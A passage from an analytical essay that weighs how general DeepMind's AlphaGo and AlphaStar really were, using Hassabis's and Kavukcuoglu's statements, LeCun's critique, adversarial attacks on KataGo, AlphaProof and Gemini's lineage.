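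Even the term "general-purpose" slightly overstated the first AlphaGo's generality. Its developers used their knowledge of Go to choose some of the networks' inputs, such as how many stones a move would capture. The policy network predicted 57.0% of expert moves with these inputs and 55.7% with only the raw board and the previous moves. Silver and colleagues found that even small gains in accuracy made the program much stronger. AlphaZero, which used one method for three board games, is better evidence of generality, but Kavukcuoglu is not credited on it.

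In *DeepMind’s work in 2016*, a review of the year in which AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind's founders Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017) wrote that they remained "a long way from anything that approximates" intelligence. As an example of the method's use outside games, they reported that "AlphaGo-like techniques" had made the buildings of Google's data centers 15% more energy efficient. The data center project seems only loosely similar to AlphaGo. In July 2016, DeepMind said it had trained neural networks on sensor records to predict a data center's energy use. AlphaGo also used deep networks, but DeepMind's description of the project doesn't mention self-play or tree search.

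Vinyals and colleagues were more specific about which parts of AlphaStar could be used elsewhere. They wrote that the reinforcement learning algorithm would work in any environment built for such training, the league in any multiplayer one, and the network on any task whose input combines images, lists and sets. Imitation was more limited because it needs a large collection of human demonstrations. Choosing which features of a human strategy the agents should follow also took knowledge of StarCraft. These limits are serious, given how badly AlphaStar did without human data and how few real-world tasks come with 971,000 recordings of skilled people doing them, as StarCraft did.

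The same paper names personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics as areas that share StarCraft's difficulties. This is another claim about the method, not the trained agent. The team didn't test AlphaStar on unfamiliar maps. Blizzard, the game's publisher, changed the set of maps a few weeks before the Battle.net test, and AlphaStar played only on the four of the seven that it had trained on. It might have managed on the other three, but a good human player can start on a new map straight away.

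By AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, Hassabis was claiming much more. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that AlphaGo's win heralded the modern era of AI. He expects a combination of AlphaGo's search and planning, Gemini's models of the world and specialized tools to "prove to be critical for AGI". Nobody can check this prediction yet. He also admits that AlphaGo fell short of true inventiveness. It found new strategies in Go, but he thinks a truly inventive system would have to come up with a game as deep as Go.

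He was more cautious in two other 2026 interviews. At Stanford's business school he called AlphaGo "maybe the start of the modern AI era" (Stanford GSB transcript, 2026). In an interview transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, and thought AGI would need all of them. Continual learning means learning from experience while in use, which AlphaGo didn't do because its networks stayed fixed during a match.

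### What Kavukcuoglu has said

Kavukcuoglu's statements about AGI are much easier to find than his statements about AlphaGo or AlphaStar. In his blog post on DeepMind's move to TensorFlow, published about six weeks after the Lee Sedol match, he named AGI as the goal of the company's research. But the post is about software, and he didn't argue in it that any game had brought that goal nearer.

His recent interviews are mostly about Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. One from November 2025 has the title "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI". Google's *Be in the know of what’s next* lists its topics as the reception of Gemini 3, benchmarks, and Gemini's ability to follow instructions, use tools and work internationally. After his promotion in August 2026 he gave at least three more:

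- Google presents one as his reflections on the path from "DeepMind’s early reinforcement learning work to Gemini". Of all the summaries, this comes closest to linking the games with AGI, but Google wrote it and it doesn't include his argument.
- The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* is about Google's AI strategy and when autonomous systems will arrive.
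- In November he talked to Hannah Fry, who presents DeepMind's podcast. The episode notes on moon.fm (2026) contrast "specialized breakthroughs like AlphaGo and AlphaFold" with his work toward general-purpose intelligence. The notes therefore class AlphaGo as specialized, but the wording is the podcast's and may not be his view.

In *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在* (2026), the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press reported Kavukcuoglu as saying that reaching AGI first was still Google's guiding aim. He attributed Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve AI systems. Hassabis had pointed in March to techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Kavukcuoglu's explanation isn't about games, though both explanations could be right.

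He may well say more about games in the full conversations, since the one with Fry lasts 47 minutes. These summaries are not evidence that he thinks little of AlphaGo, or that he agrees with Hassabis.

### LeCun's objection

LeCun, Kavukcuoglu's doctoral adviser, disputed AlphaGo's importance for AGI in a Facebook post in March 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning (learning from raw data without labels or rewards) was the cake itself, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry. He argued that researchers knew how to do supervised and reinforcement learning but not unsupervised learning.

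In later talks, he explained the reasoning by comparing how much a program can learn from different kinds of feedback. In self-play, AlphaGo's only feedback from each game was who had won, and it needed millions of games. A program that predicts the next frame of a video or the next word of a text gets feedback on every prediction.

I think most of what happened next supports him on the proportions.

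Developers of large language models first train them to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then add reinforcement learning. The first step is close to the unsupervised learning that LeCun compared to the cake. LeCun doubts that language models lead to human-level AI, so he wouldn't accept that anyone has solved unsupervised learning.

The best reply is that reinforcement learning, the "cherry" in the analogy, turned out to matter a lot. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning to a model trained on text, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, though the gain depended on what it had already learned from text.

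Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a related criticism in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), where he argues that reinforcement learning is "terrible (but everything else is much worse)". One of his reasons is that it rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. AlphaGo's policy training had the same flaw, but its effects averaged out over many games. Practice on that scale is much easier in Go than in most real-world tasks.

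### Unfamiliar strategies

David Churchill, a Canadian researcher who runs a competition for StarCraft programs, doubted that AlphaStar's skill would carry over even to new situations in the same game. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, he called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

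DeepMind had partly tested this. Vinyals and colleagues trained separate agents to play 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with flying units, and kept these agents out of the league. The main agents did better against them as training went on. This is only weak evidence against Churchill's claim, because DeepMind chose the strategies and its own agents played them.

The exhibition game that AlphaStar lost to Komincz fits Churchill's view better. Komincz kept flying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to deal with them instead of attacking. This version was an early prototype, though, and DeepMind then declared the StarCraft project complete without publishing a test of the final version against repeat opponents.

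Researchers have run that kind of test on KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. Wu based it on the self-play training and tree search of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, though DeepMind didn't build it. KataGo plays far better than any person.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it wasn't especially good at Go. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

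Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some of them stopped the original attack, but none held up against newly trained attackers:

| Defense | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training | 91% |
| Researchers alternated between training attackers and retraining the program | 81% |
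| Researchers used a different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The program had apparently learned to handle particular examples but not the general principle, which a human player can grasp after seeing it once or twice.

This is strong evidence that superhuman results in ordinary games can hide basic gaps in what a program has learned. It is weaker evidence about AlphaGo itself, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo for outsiders to attack, and the 2016 version also used human games and rollouts, which may have given it different weaknesses. The attackers could also practice indefinitely against a fixed copy of KataGo, which nobody can do with a human champion. Still, AlphaStar's exploiters were a defense much like the second one in the table, so Churchill's doubt remains plausible.

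### What carried over to Gemini

Hassabis calls AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. He describes it as a combination of language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. The unfinished proof takes the place of the board position, the next step of the proof is the move, and AlphaProof wins when Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts the proof. Together with another system, AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

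AlphaProof is good evidence that the method is general-purpose, but not that skill transfers between domains, because DeepMind trained it on mathematics and it didn't draw on any skill at Go. Formal mathematics is also similar to a game, since its rules are exact and proofs can be checked without error. And AlphaProof is more closely based on AlphaZero than on AlphaGo, which Kavukcuoglu worked on.

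The link to Gemini itself is less clear. Hassabis writes that the latest models use "some of the techniques we pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero", but he doesn't name them. He also writes that the version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad used an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", but that phrase is also vague. Google's researchers were more specific in their 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, where they wrote that they used reinforcement learning to train the model to spend extra computation on reasoning before it answers.

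AlphaGo was far stronger when it used extra computation to search than without it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin made a similar point about language models in a joint interview with Hassabis, transcribed by The Singju Post, saying that AIs are much stronger once they can think before answering. But AlphaGo's search used the rules of Go to list the legal moves and simulate exactly how each would change the board. A language model usually reasons by writing text, with no list of legal moves and no simulator to catch its mistakes.

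Reinforcement learning is also decades older than DeepMind, and OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, before Google had a comparable one. So Gemini's use of reinforcement learning doesn't show that Google got the idea from AlphaGo.

Hassabis had made the connection before the anniversary. In June 2023, six months before Google released the first Gemini, he told *Wired* that it would combine strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the abilities of large language models. He also discussed "AlphaZero type training" on top of language models in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, recorded in early 2024. These interviews show that he had the plan early, but not how much of the finished Gemini depends on it. Vinyals and colleagues documented what AlphaStar took from *IMPALA*, but Google doesn't seem to have published a similar account of what Gemini took from AlphaGo.

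DeepMind's game research also borrowed from language research. In 2019, AlphaStar used a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2017, to process its list of units. Gemini is built on the same type of network.

Some of the people who worked on the game systems also worked on Gemini. Vinyals, who co-led AlphaStar, became one of Gemini's leaders before leaving Google in 2026. In an interview that summer, which appears in Chinese in Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), he said the real aim of the later stages of training was a model that could learn new rules and adapt to new environments, more than one that excelled at mathematics or programming. He thought the most important thing still missing was the ability to keep learning from real experience.

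General models have since begun to play games, which tests transfer more directly than AlphaGo or AlphaStar did. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro used some general knowledge to complete *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game, in a project by the independent developer Joel Zhang. But its first full run took about 813 hours, while most people need a few dozen, and Zhang gave it extra software to help it read the map and plan. Its training data probably also included text about the game.

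Google DeepMind also has an agent called SIMA 2, which uses Gemini to play in three-dimensional virtual worlds. When DeepMind introduced SIMA 2 in November 2025, the company reported that it could follow instructions in games it hadn't trained on, including the Viking survival game *ASKA*. AlphaStar never had to do that, though SIMA 2 didn't have to beat the best human players, and much of what it knows about unfamiliar games comes from Gemini's training on text and images.
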